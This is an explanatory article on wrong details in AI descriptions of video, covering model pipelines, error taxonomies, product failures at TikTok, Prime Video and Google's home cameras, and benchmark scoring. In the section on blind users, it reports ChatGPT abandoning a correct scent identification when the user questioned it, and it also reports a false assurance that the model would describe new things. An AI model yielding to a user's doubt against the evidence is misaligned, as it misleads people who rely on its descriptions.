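# Wrong and inconsistent details in AI descriptions of video

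## How a model describes a video and what counts as a wrong detail

A video-language model is an AI system that takes a video and a written request and answers in text. People use such models to caption clips, summarise recordings and answer questions about footage. The answers are often right in outline but wrong in some detail. For example, a model may correctly describe someone as drinking but name the wrong drink. Researchers usually call such an error a hallucination, a term carried over from earlier work on text and image models.

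An invented clip shows the problem in small. It lasts ten seconds, at the common rate of 30 frames per second. A woman in a green jacket sits in a hotel lobby and drinks tea from a paper cup. The tag of a tea bag hangs over the rim, and there is a reception desk behind her. In reply to a request for a description, a model writes that a woman in a blue coat is drinking coffee in an airport lounge. The woman, the cup and the drinking are right. The drink, the colour and the place are wrong, and nothing in the sentence marks them off from the rest. (No real model produced this sentence.)

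### From frames to words

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, a survey of the field, describe the usual design. A video encoder computes numerical features from the frames. A connector converts those features into vectors that a language model can take as input. The language model, which has already learned from large amounts of text, then writes the answer. In symbols,

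z = P(E(x)),

where x is the series of frames, E the encoder, P the connector and z the list of vectors, or visual tokens, that reaches the language model. The language model has no other access to the picture. If a detail is missing from z, any word the model writes about it has to come from somewhere else.

**Frame sampling.** The first losses occur before the encoder runs. By default, all Gemini models, including the current Gemini 4, take one frame per second, according to Google's developer documentation page *Video understanding*. The model therefore receives only 10 of the invented clip's 300 frames. Google warns that this rate may miss details in videos with rapid motion or quick scene changes.

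How much sparse sampling matters depends on how long a detail stays in view. Suppose the tag on the tea bag faced the camera for only half a second. Frames sampled one second apart would catch it half the time, and if they missed it, no later step could recover it. But the green jacket and the lobby are visible in every frame. Sparse sampling could therefore explain why a model mistook the tea for coffee in that version of the clip, but it is a poor explanation for why the model described the jacket as a blue coat.

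Other models sample differently. *VideoNet* (2026), a dataset for recognising specialised actions, lists recommended settings of two frames per second for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, one frame per second for OpenAI's GPT models, and at most 48 evenly spaced frames for InternVL3.5, however long the video is. In a ten-minute video, 48 frames are more than twelve seconds apart. The open model in the *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) samples one frame per second by default, up to a limit of 256 frames, which a video reaches after a little over four minutes.

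The actual frame rate can also differ from the setting. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026), a paper on attacks against these models, lists the frames Qwen3-VL takes from a five-second clip. A setting of one frame per second should give five frames, but the software rounds down to an even number and takes four, about 1.7 seconds apart. A setting of half a frame per second gives the same four.

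Google now also offers an alternative to fixed sampling. In September, *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) announced an "agentic" mode, in which the model chooses which parts of a video to load and can go back over a moment at a higher frame rate. Developers have to switch it on, and Google recommends fixed sampling for clips under five minutes. With fixed sampling, a ten-second clip would normally be loaded as ten stills.

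The vision encoder divides each frame into small square patches and computes a list of numbers for each patch. Qwen3-VL starts from SigLIP-2, an encoder trained to match images with text (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). This training rewards the distinctions that people make in captions. If most captions of a scene like this one would read "woman with a hot drink", training has done little to make the encoder represent a tea tag sharply. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of hallucination in video models, attributes many errors about time to encoders designed for still images and to connectors that pool features together, since both tend to discard the cues that show how something moves.

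**Compression into visual tokens.** The connector then usually shortens the list of features. In Qwen3-VL, it merges each two-by-two block of features into a single visual token. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* reports that, for video of 896 by 512 pixels, a grid of 56 by 32 patches becomes a grid of 28 by 16 tokens, or 448, and each set of 448 covers two consecutive sampled frames. Each token therefore covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels across two frames. A tea tag twelve pixels wide would share its token with the rim of the cup and whatever lies behind it.

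Google's *Media resolution* lists about 70 tokens per frame for Gemini 4 by default and about 280 at the high setting. The audio adds 25 tokens per second at either setting. These figures give the following token counts for the ten-second clip.

| Model and setting | Frames | Visual tokens per frame | Visual tokens in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4, default | 10 | 70 | 700 |
| Gemini 4, high resolution | 10 | 280 | 2,800 |
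| Qwen3-VL, two frames per second, 896 × 512 pixels | 20 | 224 (448 per pair) | 4,480 |

With 250 tokens for sound, the default Gemini input comes to 950 tokens. (Google's two pages differ slightly, as the video understanding page still lists 66 and 258 tokens per frame, which would make 660 or 2,580 for the clip's frames.) Wu and colleagues note that developers of closed systems such as Gemini disclose few design details, so there is no public account of how the 70 tokens relate to areas of the picture. If they divided an 896 by 512 frame evenly, each would cover a square about 81 pixels on a side, which could easily contain the whole cup.

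More tokens preserve finer evidence but take more time and money to process. Wu and colleagues write that strong compression can remove brief events and small objects. Space is limited for a long video, because the frames, instructions and answer must all fit within a fixed number of tokens, but this is hardly a constraint for a ten-second clip. Gemini models with room for a million tokens can take up to three hours of video at the default resolution, and the invented clip would need only 14,000 visual tokens at five frames per second and high resolution. The sparse input is a default that saves money and time. Google calls it sufficient for most description tasks and recommends the high setting for dense text or small details within frames. A tea tag is a small detail, but a user who just wants a description can't know beforehand that the answer will depend on one.

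**The language model.** The last component receives the visual tokens and the user's request, and writes its answer one word (strictly, one word or piece of a word) at a time. If q is the request and w₁ to wₙ are the words of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

p(w₁, …, wₙ | z, q) = p(w₁ | z, q) × p(w₂ | w₁, z, q) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁, z, q).

Each factor is the probability of the next word, given the video, the request and all the words so far. If the model has written "a woman is drinking" and the visual tokens for the cup are ambiguous, the next word might be "coffee" with probability 0.6 and "tea" with probability 0.4 (these numbers are invented, like the clip). Some of that preference may come from the visual tokens and some from the language prior, which is how probable each word would be without the video, based on the model's training text and captions.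 The model has to produce a next word even when the visual evidence is unclear, so it will name a specific drink unless it has learned to write something vaguer, such as "a hot drink".

Each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the words after it, so writing "coffee" can make the rest of the description more likely to fit a place where people buy coffee in paper cups. The reader sees only the chosen word, so "coffee" looks the same at a probability of 0.6 as at 0.99. This is one reason why a wrong detail reads as confidently as a right one.

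Errors in the order of events can also arise at this step, because the language model has to work out from its input when each frame occurred. To help with this, Qwen3-VL puts a written timestamp in the input before each pair of frames, and MOSS-VL puts one before each frame.

How well the components work together depends on the examples they were trained on. The first stage of Qwen3-VL's joint training adjusted only the connector, using data that included image captions. The Qwen Team used an earlier Qwen model to rewrite many of the captions in its training data to make them richer. A rewritten caption that names the wrong drink would train the model on an error, though the technical report gives no figure for how often that happens. Later training can reward faithful answers, but according to Wu and colleagues, this helps only as far as the feedback can distinguish a grounded answer from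 a fluent one that the video does not support.

### What counts as a hallucination

Huang and colleagues define a video hallucination as output that is coherent and plausible but contradicts the observable evidence in the video. *VidOmni-Bench* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models can verify descriptions, uses a wider criterion. It splits a description into sentences and counts a sentence as correct only if the video supports it.

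The two definitions differ on a sentence such as "She is waiting for a friend," which the clip neither contradicts nor supports. Read literally, the first definition does not count it as a hallucination, but the second does. The difference is smaller in practice, because Huang and colleagues also classify claims without visual evidence as hallucinations. It is more useful to define a hallucination broadly, as a statement in the output that the video contradicts or does not support.

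Under this definition the standard is the video, which can differ from what was true in the room. Wu and colleagues point out that a recording keeps only part of a scene, so different states of the world can produce the same footage. If the cup had a lid and no tag, for example, tea and coffee would look the same, and "She is drinking coffee" would be unsupported even if the cup held coffee. The right response would be abstention, which means saying that the video does not settle the question. Kim and colleagues gave their human annotators a similar option. They had five people label each sentence Correct, Incorrect or Unknown, and dropped a sentence from the test if the majority label was Unknown.

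A description is also judged against the whole video, not just the frames that reached the model. If the tea tag shows only between two sampled frames, a person who watches the clip can still see it. "Coffee" is therefore still an error, even though the sampling explains it and suggests a remedy.

Some cases are unclear under any definition. If a model describes a green jacket as a "blue coat", the colour is wrong, but whether "coat" is also wrong depends on the jacket and on how strict the person judging it is. Calling tea "a drink" is less specific but true.

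### Kinds of wrong detail

*Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (Chen, Mahmood and Dras, 2026), which is mainly about detecting errors automatically, lists eight kinds of error. The examples below apply them to the invented clip.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The text adds something absent or denies something present | A suitcase beside the woman, where the floor is empty |
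| Category | A visible thing gets the wrong kind | Coffee for tea |
| Attribute | A visible thing gets the wrong property | Blue for green |
| Quantity | The number is wrong | Two women for one |
| Spatial relation | The positions are wrong | The reception desk in front of her, when it is behind her |
| Action | Someone does the wrong thing | She stirs the tea, when she only drinks it |
| Order | Real events come in the wrong sequence | She puts the cup down and then drinks, when the reverse happens |
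| Camera | A camera movement or a cut is wrong | The camera zooms in, when it stays still |

Calling the lobby an airport lounge is an error that is hard to place in this list. Chen and colleagues treat an invented scene as an existence error, but the lobby does appear in the video and only its name is wrong, so the mistake seems closer to a category error. A separate term, "scene error", avoids this dispute. It means that the description names the wrong place or setting.

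Kim and colleagues use a different scheme. Their annotators marked the wrong words in each incorrect sentence and sorted them into ten categories. Five concern what a single frame shows (object, relation, location, direction and illusion), and five concern time (action, order, causality, frequency and change of state). Both schemes include mistakes that a person could spot in one still image.

Huang and colleagues built their taxonomy on another principle. Their survey covers research up to January 2026 and deals with what video adds to still images, namely time, context and sound. They note that errors about objects, attributes and relations have been well studied in image models, and they leave those errors to that literature. What remains falls under two headings, according to whether there is visual evidence for the thing described:

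- In *dynamic distortion* the evidence is there and the model misrepresents how it unfolds or hangs together. It gets the order, the length or the number of events wrong, or it merges two people or two scenes into one.
- In *content fabrication* the evidence is absent. The model infers an action from an object or an event from a setting, as when a kitchen leads to a report of cooking, or it lets the sound override the picture.

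The paper's example is the sentence "A person is standing up." If the video shows the person sitting down, the model has reversed the movement, and the error is dynamic distortion. If the person never moves, the error is content fabrication.

None of the three errors in the invented description fits this taxonomy well. Calling tea coffee and calling green blue are static mistakes about things in plain view. The airport lounge would fit if the clip had cut from an airport to a hotel and the model had blended the two scenes, but the clip is one continuous shot. This limit is reasonable for the survey's purpose, but it means the taxonomy doesn't cover everything that goes wrong in video descriptions. Most models receive a video as a series of stills, so they can make the same mistakes with video that they make with stills. Benchmarks also cover some kinds of error more than others. By Chen and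 colleagues' count, all eight earlier video benchmarks that they compare cover errors of action, five cover errors of attribute, and none has a category for mistaking a visible thing for another kind of thing.

Under either kind of scheme, the finished sentence does not show which processing step failed. The model might have written "coffee" because the tag was visible only between sampled frames, because the tag was too small for its token to capture, or because a language prior favoured coffee despite good visual evidence. Distinguishing these causes requires changing the input or looking inside the model.

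### Wrong, omitted and inconsistent details

The description "A woman sits in a hotel lobby" contains no errors, but it omits the tea and the jacket. Omissions have to be measured differently from errors. An evaluator can check a false statement against the video alone, but every description leaves out nearly everything in view, so an omission counts only relative to a list of what the description should contain, usually a reference text that a person has written or checked. A model that writes one cautious sentence will make few errors and many omissions.

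A single mistake can be wrongly counted as both a false detail and an omission. If a caption mentions coffee where the reference has tea, a careless comparison would record coffee as a false claim and tea as a missing one. *MotionAtlas* (2026), a dataset of detailed descriptions of movement, counts a detail as missed if the caption leaves it out entirely, and as wrong if the caption mentions it but gives it a false value. By that rule, the coffee is one error and no omission.

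A model is inconsistent when it gives different answers about the same detail of the same clip, either on a second run or in response to a different prompt. If it answers "tea" and then "coffee", at least one of them is wrong, and a reader can tell this without watching the video. "Tea" and "a hot drink" can both be true. A second description that doesn't mention the drink omits a detail but doesn't conflict with the first. *MotionAtlas* uses such conflicts to prepare its data. A model describes each event twice, and a comparison step then extracts the claims on which the two versions disagree.

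Inconsistency and error are only loosely connected. In the earlier example, "coffee" has a probability of 0.6 and "tea" 0.4. If each run draws its word independently, two runs name different drinks 48 percent of the time. Both say "coffee", the wrong answer, 36 percent of the time and "tea", the right one, 16 percent, so when they agree, they are more often wrong than right. If the software always picks the most probable word instead, the model gives the same wrong answer on every run.

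## Errors reported in products people use

People usually want a description of a video because they have not watched it, so they can't easily notice a mistake. The errors that become public are mostly ones that somebody could recognise from other knowledge, such as a fan who knows when a series is set or a dog owner who knows that the animal on the couch is not a cat. Since October 2025, journalists and users have documented many such cases in products that the public was already using.

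### Video summaries on TikTok and Prime Video

Early in 2026, TikTok tested "AI overviews" with some users in the United States and the Philippines. These short texts appeared beneath a video and described its content or gave some background. Posts about the feature began to appear in January, and in late April several users and creators shared examples of absurd mistakes. By 9 May TikTok had dropped the general descriptions, according to *TikTok scales back AI-generated video descriptions after absurd errors* (2026), a BBC report carried by the Sri Lankan news site Ada Derana. Business Insider had reported the change first.

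One TikTok AI overview described a video of the dancer Charli D'Amelio as a "collection of various blueberries with different toppings". She was talking to the camera, according to another news report, *TikTok's AI Overviews Probably Thinks This Story Is a Blueberry*. Overviews also described a performance by two ballroom dancers as "a person repeatedly striking their head with a rubber chicken" and a comedy skit as a demonstration of a clever way to cut through water. The BBC also saw screenshots of accurate overviews.

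These errors are worse than mistaking coffee for tea, because they get the gist wrong as well as the details. Overviews of two other videos described a person repeatedly striking their head with a hammer, though neither video contained violence or tools. It is hard to see how three unrelated videos could each have led a model to nearly the same strange sentence. The fault may lie outside the model's reading of the images, for instance in software that passed it no usable frames, but this is a guess. TikTok says it found the cause but did not say what it was. The feature now only suggests products similar to the items in a video, which is a narrower task but still requires the software to recognise the items.

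Amazon withdrew a similar feature in December 2025. Its streaming service, Prime Video, had begun testing AI-made recaps the month before, short videos that summed up a season with clips and a synthetic voice-over. The recap of the first season of *Fallout*, a drama about the world after a nuclear war, placed the flashbacks in 1950s America, although they take place in 2077. TheWrap's *Amazon Puts Error-Riddled AI 'Fallout' Recap Back in the Vault* traces the mistake to the show's retro-futuristic design, which makes the scenes before the bombs fall look like the 1950s. The recap also misrepresented the end of the season by saying that The Ghoul tells the heroine, Lucy, she can "die or leave with him", which wrongly implies that he would kill her if she refused.

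Amazon pulled its AI-powered recap of *Fallout* after viewers spotted errors in it. Slashdot's *Amazon Prime Video Pulls AI-Powered Recaps After Fallout Flub* (2025) reported that recaps had also disappeared from the other four shows in the test.

The wrong date is instructive because it fits the pictures. Someone who saw only a few stills from those scenes might well say "1950s" too, and would need the story to know better. If TheWrap is right about the cause, the model did not misread anything in the frames. It drew a reasonable conclusion from them that the rest of the series contradicts. (TheWrap's explanation comes from outside Amazon, and a system that worked mainly from dialogue could have reached the same wrong date by another route.)

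### Descriptions from home security cameras

The most detailed reports concern Gemini for Home, which applies one of Google's Gemini models to recordings from the company's Nest cameras. Google opened it to early-access users in October 2025. When a camera records an event, the model describes the clip, and the owner gets a short version on their phone. A daily summary called the Home Brief covers the day's events, and a search function called Ask Home answers questions about past recordings. Owners can judge the output unusually well because they know their own homes, pets and cars.

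Whitwam (2025) reviewed the service for the technology site Ars Technica in *Unexpectedly, a deer briefly entered the family room*. Chokkattu's *Gemini in Google Home Keeps Mistaking My Dog for a Cat* (2025) and a 9to5Google review each followed about two weeks of use. Two Android Authority articles, *People think Google Home's latest feature might be in need of an exorcism* (2025) and the later *Google Home is hallucinating fictional identities* (2025), collected users' experiences from Reddit. The table lists some of the errors, using terms from the earlier list of error kinds where they fit.

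| Description | What was there | Kind of error | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deer in the family room | A dog | Category | Whitwam |
| A white cat on the couch | A dog | Category | Chokkattu |
| A rake | A leaf blower | Category, with inconsistency | 9to5Google |
| A bicycle | A disc golf cart | Category | 9to5Google |
| A gray car, in some descriptions | A blue car | Attribute, with inconsistency | 9to5Google |
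| A person walking up the stairs | A person walking along the sidewalk | Action | Chokkattu |
| A person in the family room | Nobody | Existence | Whitwam |
| A white Tesla Model 3 | A Toyota Corolla | Category | A user quoted by Android Authority |
| "Michael" taking out the trash | The user, in a home with no Michael | Invented name | A user quoted by Android Authority |

Category errors are the most common kind here, and most are harmless. Whitwam never seriously believed that a deer had got into the house. 9to5Google relates a worse case found by The Verge, in which a homeowner walked past the camera with a shotgun and the description called it a "garden tool". The service also failed to name a knife. 9to5Google's reviewer noticed that descriptions tend to be vague about objects the model identifies with low confidence. A vague description of the shotgun would have been acceptable, but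 "garden tool" is false and hides the detail that the owner of a security camera would most want to know.

Whitwam was notified several times of a person indoors when the camera had recorded a dog or an empty room. After a few of these false alarms, he expected to ignore such a notice even if it was right. He could not go back to basic notifications because Google does not let subscribers keep them while turning off the AI descriptions.

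In the leaf blower case, the description switched to a rake partway through a single event, although the man was still using the same machine. The later frames were different, perhaps from a worse angle, so this doesn't quite show that the model would give two answers about identical footage. Changing daylight could also explain why the car was described sometimes as blue and sometimes as gray. Only repeated runs on the same clip, such as those by the GDELT Project, which monitors the world's news, can rule out differences in the footage.

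**Corrections from the owner.** Google encourages users to correct the service. After Whitwam told it that his animals were dogs, it reported deer less often, but some descriptions then mentioned a deer that was "probably" just a dog. Chokkattu told Ask Home that he had a dog and no cat. The assistant accepted the correction, but the cat alerts continued. If a correction reaches the model as a line of text, as seems likely, it changes which animals the model is likely to report but not the visual tokens. That would help explain why some descriptions hedge between a deer and a dog.

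The Home Brief adds a second stage at which a description can go wrong. According to Whitwam, the model summarises clips of events rather than processing all the footage, and the service condenses those summaries into the brief at the end of the day. If the second step uses only the text, it cannot check a description against the video, so an error about a clip carries over into the brief. Chokkattu's brief, for example, reported that a white cat walked into the living room in the early morning and sat on the couch.

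Condensing can also turn true descriptions into a false statement. Suppose that one clip yields "a man carries a box to the door" and another, ten minutes later, "a man sits on the couch". Both could be right if the first man is a courier and the second is the owner, but a brief stating that a man brought a box and then sat down would merge them into one person. In the published cases it is often hard to tell which stage failed. One user quoted by Android Authority received a brief in which someone repeatedly walked into the living room, sat in a recliner and came back in the evening, on a day when nobody had been home. Another said that the indoor cameras mistook the lights of passing cars for a person moving in the room. A few such errors would be enough to produce a brief like the one about the recliner.

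**Invented names.** Unlike the other details, a person's name can't be seen in a camera image of their face. Google's Familiar Faces system lets owners attach names to people the cameras often see, but a user whom the system called "Michael" had never entered that name. Another user, a man who lives alone and has one dog, was described as "Sarah" walking her dogs. Android Authority notes that nobody has verified either account. Google replied that the descriptions rely on Familiar Faces and that it was investing heavily in accurate identification. Reliance on Familiar Faces might explain why one known person is mistaken for another, but not why a description includes a name that nobody supplied. A Reddit commenter suggested that the language model had produced a name that suited the sentence. If so, the name came entirely from the language prior.

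A Google spokesperson told Whitwam, about the dogs, that accuracy depends partly on "the visual details available in the camera clip" and that Gemini can make "inferential mistakes". The spokesperson did not separate errors caused by unclear pictures from those caused by bad guesses. Google has not withdrawn the service, and a July 2026 version of its help page, *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, lists 20 countries where subscribers can get it. The descriptions used only the pictures when Whitwam tried them, but they can now include nine kinds of sound, among them barking, breaking glass and gunshots.

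### An audit of video search

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello checked many more statements from video search, in which a model finds videos relevant to a question and answers from them, with links. For *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2025), they sent 2,109 questions about medicine, economics and general knowledge to Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, and asked for claims backed by YouTube videos. After they dropped very short claims and claims that cited more than one video, 11,943 pairs of a claim and its cited video remained. Three language models from different companies then judged these pairs.

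The judges in this main test read each video's title, description, upload date and automatic speech transcript, but did not see the video. The audit therefore mostly tests whether Gemini faithfully reported what people said. It provides little evidence about whether Gemini gets visual details right, such as coats and cups.

Between 3.7 and 18.7 percent of the claims lacked support, depending on the judge and the subject. The choice of judge mattered more:

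| Judge | Unsupported claims, lowest to highest subject |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.7 to 6.5 percent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.8 to 6.0 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2 to 18.7 percent |

Much of the gap comes from how strictly each judge treats exaggeration. Of the claims GPT-5.2 rejected, it classed 60 to 66 percent as overstated, meaning they went further than the source in scope or certainty. The other two judges classed most of their rejections as unverifiable, because the claims contained specific details, such as dates or names, that were not in the text. Contradictions made up less than a fifth of the rejections for every judge and subject. Two people labelled about a hundred claims each, and the judges agreed with them 80 to 95 percent of the time.

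A claim that can't be verified from a transcript may still be true of the video. For example, a presenter might hold up a chart without reading out the number on it. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello tested this on a sample in which half the claims had passed the text check and half had failed. Gemini 3 Flash, given the video as well as the text, accepted 624 of 997 claims (62.6 percent). That is about 125 more than half, equal to a quarter of the claims that had failed on text alone. They warn against applying these proportions to the whole audit, because they did not draw the sample at random. The result does suggest that the text check counted some good claims as bad. Most of the failed claims failed again with the video available, though the judge at this stage belonged to the same family as the model under test.

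The audit is also a limited guide to description errors. A claim can fail because Gemini misreported a video or cited the wrong one, and the researchers could not tell from the outside which had happened. The two failures also look alike to users. An exact percentage next to a link seems more trustworthy than a vague statement, and checking it may mean searching an hour of footage.

### Blind and low-vision users

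For people who cannot see the screen, a wrong description may be the only one they have. Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, watched eight blind or low-vision people use ChatGPT's live video feature, which OpenAI released in December 2024. The participants pointed a phone camera at their surroundings and asked questions aloud to complete tasks such as telling spice bottles apart and finding an umbrella in a room.

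ChatGPT often did well when the object was still and clearly in view. For example, it correctly picked out the chocolate bar with the most cocoa from three labels. When the view was poor, it tended to answer with what is usually true. It told a participant who asked about the calories in some juice cartons that juice typically has around 150 to 170 per serving, but the cartons in the test had 100 or 35. It told another, who was facing a wooden door, that the elevator should be behind it. When she questioned this, ChatGPT replied that it had assumed so from typical building layouts. A model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence, but the answer itself looks like a guess from general knowledge. Other answers had no evident basis. ChatGPT told one person that the umbrella was "inside your bed", in a room with no bed, and told another that there was a staircase behind her, but the researchers'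 recording showed none.

In one exchange, a participant was holding two spray bottles, both scented with ruby grapefruit, and ChatGPT named the scent correctly. When she asked whether it was sure the scent wasn't peppermint citrus, ChatGPT changed its answer to peppermint citrus. It gave the same answer when she asked what was written on the label. Asked where ruby grapefruit had come from, it said it had misspoken. From the conversation alone, the participant could tell that one of the answers was wrong, but not which one.

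Participants caught other mistakes by testing the system or by using their other senses. One man doubted ChatGPT's assurance that it would describe new things as he moved the camera, so he tested it by panning around the room, and it said nothing. Several relied on hearing, touch or a cane for anything that affected their safety. Chang and colleagues give no overall count of errors, and their examples come from an early version of the feature.

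Error counts are available for AI descriptions of photographs but not of live video. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026), 20 blind or low-vision people each used a photo description app for two weeks in late 2024. The app ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, took single photographs and answered follow-up questions. The researchers graded both right and wrong answers across 551 diary entries.

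Of the opening descriptions, 91.8 percent contained no invented detail. The answers to follow-up questions were much worse: 22.2 percent were incorrect, and in another 10.8 percent the model declined to answer. This difference makes sense because the app's instructions limited the opening description to one sentence, so the model could stick to whatever was obvious in the photograph. A follow-up question was about a particular detail, often small print. When the question concerned text or graphics, 34.6 percent of the answers contained at least one error. Some of these errors were small but serious, such as reporting a 100 mg dose as 200 mg.

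Users had no easy way to notice such errors, and they rated the information 3.76 out of 5 for trustworthiness on average. They found mistakes when they already knew part of the answer, asked a sighted person, or acted on what the app had told them. One man discovered that the app had misread his airplane seat number when it caused confusion during boarding. Low satisfaction ratings often came from cases like his, where the user discovered the error, but a description with an unnoticed error can still be rated 5 out of 5.

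In *ViDscribe* (Cheema, Elahimanesh and colleagues, 2026), eight blind people spent a week with a tool that used Gemini 3 Pro to describe YouTube videos and answer questions about them. They watched 81 videos and asked 66 questions. They rated the answers 3.27 out of 5 for accuracy, though this measures only how accurate the answers seemed to them. Cheema and colleagues think the ratings suffered because of frame sampling. The tool answered from the current frame and a few next to it, so some participants had to rewind to the right moment before asking.

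The other study, *ADCanvas* (2026), followed blind video creators who used an AI agent to write audio descriptions, the spoken commentary that tells blind viewers what is on screen. One creator noticed that an answer mentioned a microwave that did not appear in the automatically written description, and asked whether the video really contained one. He noticed the conflict by comparing two outputs of the system, so if both had mentioned the microwave, he would have had no reason to ask. The researchers found the agent's information generally accurate. They also counted 18 "incongruent" responses, in which the agent did something other than what the person wanted, such as editing the script in reply to a question, so the figure is not a count of visual errors.

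### Why case reports do not give a rate

The reports from TikTok, Amazon and Google's cameras show that wrong details reach the public, including mistakes about objects, colours, actions, settings and people, but not how often this happens, because nobody counted the correct descriptions. Whitwam judged that Gemini labelled most clips correctly but still made mistakes daily. Some users quoted by Android Authority called their briefs "spot on". A hundred screenshots of absurd errors a day could come from a service that produces a million descriptions and gets one in ten thousand wrong, or from one that produces ten thousand and gets one in a hundred wrong.

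Incident databases can group many errors into one entry, so they don't show how common errors are. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor that lists *TikTok Scales Back AI Video Summaries After Generating Bizarre Errors* as a single entry, regardless of how many wrong overviews TikTok published.

Such reports are also an unreliable guide to how common each kind of error is. People share a description of a dancer as blueberries because it is funny, and they report an intruder who was not there because it frightened them. They would probably not notice a blue coat described as green in a stranger's video, so minor errors about attributes such as color may be far more common than the published cases suggest. Measuring how often these errors occur requires choosing the clips before seeing any answers and then grading every answer, including the correct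 ones.

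## Tests that ask yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions

Tests are easiest to grade when each answer is "yes", "no" or a letter. Several groups have built such tests for video since 2024, and the best scores on them range from under 40 percent to over 90 percent. Much of that range is due to how the tests are designed rather than to the models.

### Paired questions

A question test starts from a true statement about a clip, such as "She is drinking tea." The test writer changes one detail to make a false version, "She is drinking coffee," and turns both statements into questions. The false version has to be plausible, because a model could answer "Is she drinking petrol?" correctly from general knowledge, without using the video.

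The simplest score is the percentage of individual questions a model answers correctly. This method overrates a model that always says yes, since it gets "Is she drinking tea?" right whenever she is, even if it ignores the clip. Paired scoring removes this advantage by giving credit only if the model accepts a true statement and rejects a matching false one.

Suppose a model accepts a true statement with probability a and rejects a false one with probability b. If a test has equal numbers of true and false statements, the expected score on single questions is (a + b)/2. If the two answers in a pair are independent, the expected score on pairs is a × b.

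| Model | Single questions | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 50 percent | 0 percent |
| Flips a coin for each answer | 50 percent | 25 percent |
| Right 90 percent of the time, independently | 90 percent | 81 percent |

A model's answers to the two questions in a pair may not be independent. If it answers a fraction a of one kind of question correctly and a fraction b of the other, the share of pairs in which it gets both right lies between a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of a and b. A model that is right 90 percent of the time on each kind could therefore get anything from 80 to 90 percent of pairs right.

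In a multiple-choice question, the model must pick the true statement from a list that includes several false ones, so it can't answer yes to everything. With four options, random guessing scores 25 percent on average.

### VideoHallucer and yes-bias

Yuxuan Wang and colleagues released VideoHallucer in 2024. It has 1,800 questions about 948 videos and uses paired scoring. *Enhancing Video Representations with Spatiotemporal-Semantic Residual to Mitigate Hallucinations* (2026) lists VideoHallucer's five kinds of error: object and relation, time, semantic detail, and two "extrinsic" kinds for claims that go beyond the video. Static mistakes fall mostly under object and relation or semantic detail. For the invented clip, one pair of questions might be about whether the reception desk is behind the woman or in front of her, and another about whether her jacket is green or blue.

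The best result in the survey by Huang and colleagues is 37.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 1.5, a model from 2024. Gong, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Beneath the Scores*, ran five open systems on the test and split the results in a useful way:

| System | True statements accepted | False twins rejected | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.6 percent | 68.8 percent | 49.6 percent |
| VideoMind-7B | 76.3 percent | 64.6 percent | 46.8 percent |
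| Qwen2-VL-7B | 76.4 percent | 64.3 percent | 46.6 percent |
| Video-R1 | 81.1 percent | 55.5 percent | 42.6 percent |
| EVA | 88.3 percent | 45.8 percent | 39.1 percent |

EVA, which has separate components for finding the relevant moment, looking at it and answering, scores highest on true statements but lowest on pairs. The likely explanation is yes-bias, a tendency to answer "yes" whatever the video shows. A system with this bias gains on the true statements but loses more on the false ones. VideoHallucer also measures the bias directly by comparing a model's share of "yes" answers with the correct share.

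If EVA's two answers were independent, it would get both right in 40.4 percent of pairs, close to its actual 39.1 percent. All five systems score between one and three points lower than they would if their answers were independent. This happens when a system gives both twins the same answer slightly more often than its separate scores would predict.

These are not leading models. In October, Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2026) reported similar scores in *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation*: 52.0 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 46.5 for its 3B version, and under 28 for two older models, Video-LLaVA-7B and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B. The two teams' figures for Qwen2.5-VL-7B differ by more than two points, so a gap of that size between models tested in different papers is weak evidence that one is better. All these scores combine the five kinds of error, so they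 don't show how often a model mistook a colour or an object.

### VidHalluc and EventHallusion

Two other tests from 2024 focus on what happens in a video. One of them, *VidHalluc* (Li, Im and Fazli, 2024), pairs clips instead of sentences. Li and colleagues had noticed that vision encoders often fail to tell apart two clips that look different but have similar meanings, so they collected 5,002 videos around such pairs. The questions cover actions, the order of events and changes of scene. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, scored 81.2 percent, the best result that Huang and colleagues list. Two other tests, INFACT and VidPair-Halluc, also vary the footage.

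EventHallusion has 711 questions about 400 videos. It tests for one form of content fabrication, in which a model infers an event from the setting. GPT-4o scored 91.9 percent. Cai and colleagues report a much lower 49.2 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a smaller model and its figure combines scores for answering questions with scores for writing descriptions.

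Neither test does much to measure errors in details such as tea and coffee. A model could recognise every action in VidHalluc and still get the colour of a coat wrong.

### MESH on people's appearance

*MESH* (Yang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed results on appearance. Its roughly 140,000 questions are mainly about clips from television series, already annotated with people, objects and actions. Each yes-or-no question asks about either something in the clip (a target) or something that is not (a trap). Each multiple-choice question offers one target and three traps.

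For objects, the traps come from other kinds of places. If a clip shows a living room, the trap might be a whiteboard, which belongs in a classroom. GPT-4o answered 92.6 percent of the yes-or-no questions correctly, but this probably overstates how well it would tell a cup of tea from coffee in a hotel lobby. Its language prior helps it reject the whiteboard, which is unlikely in a living room, but doesn't help with the cup because both drinks are equally plausible in a lobby.

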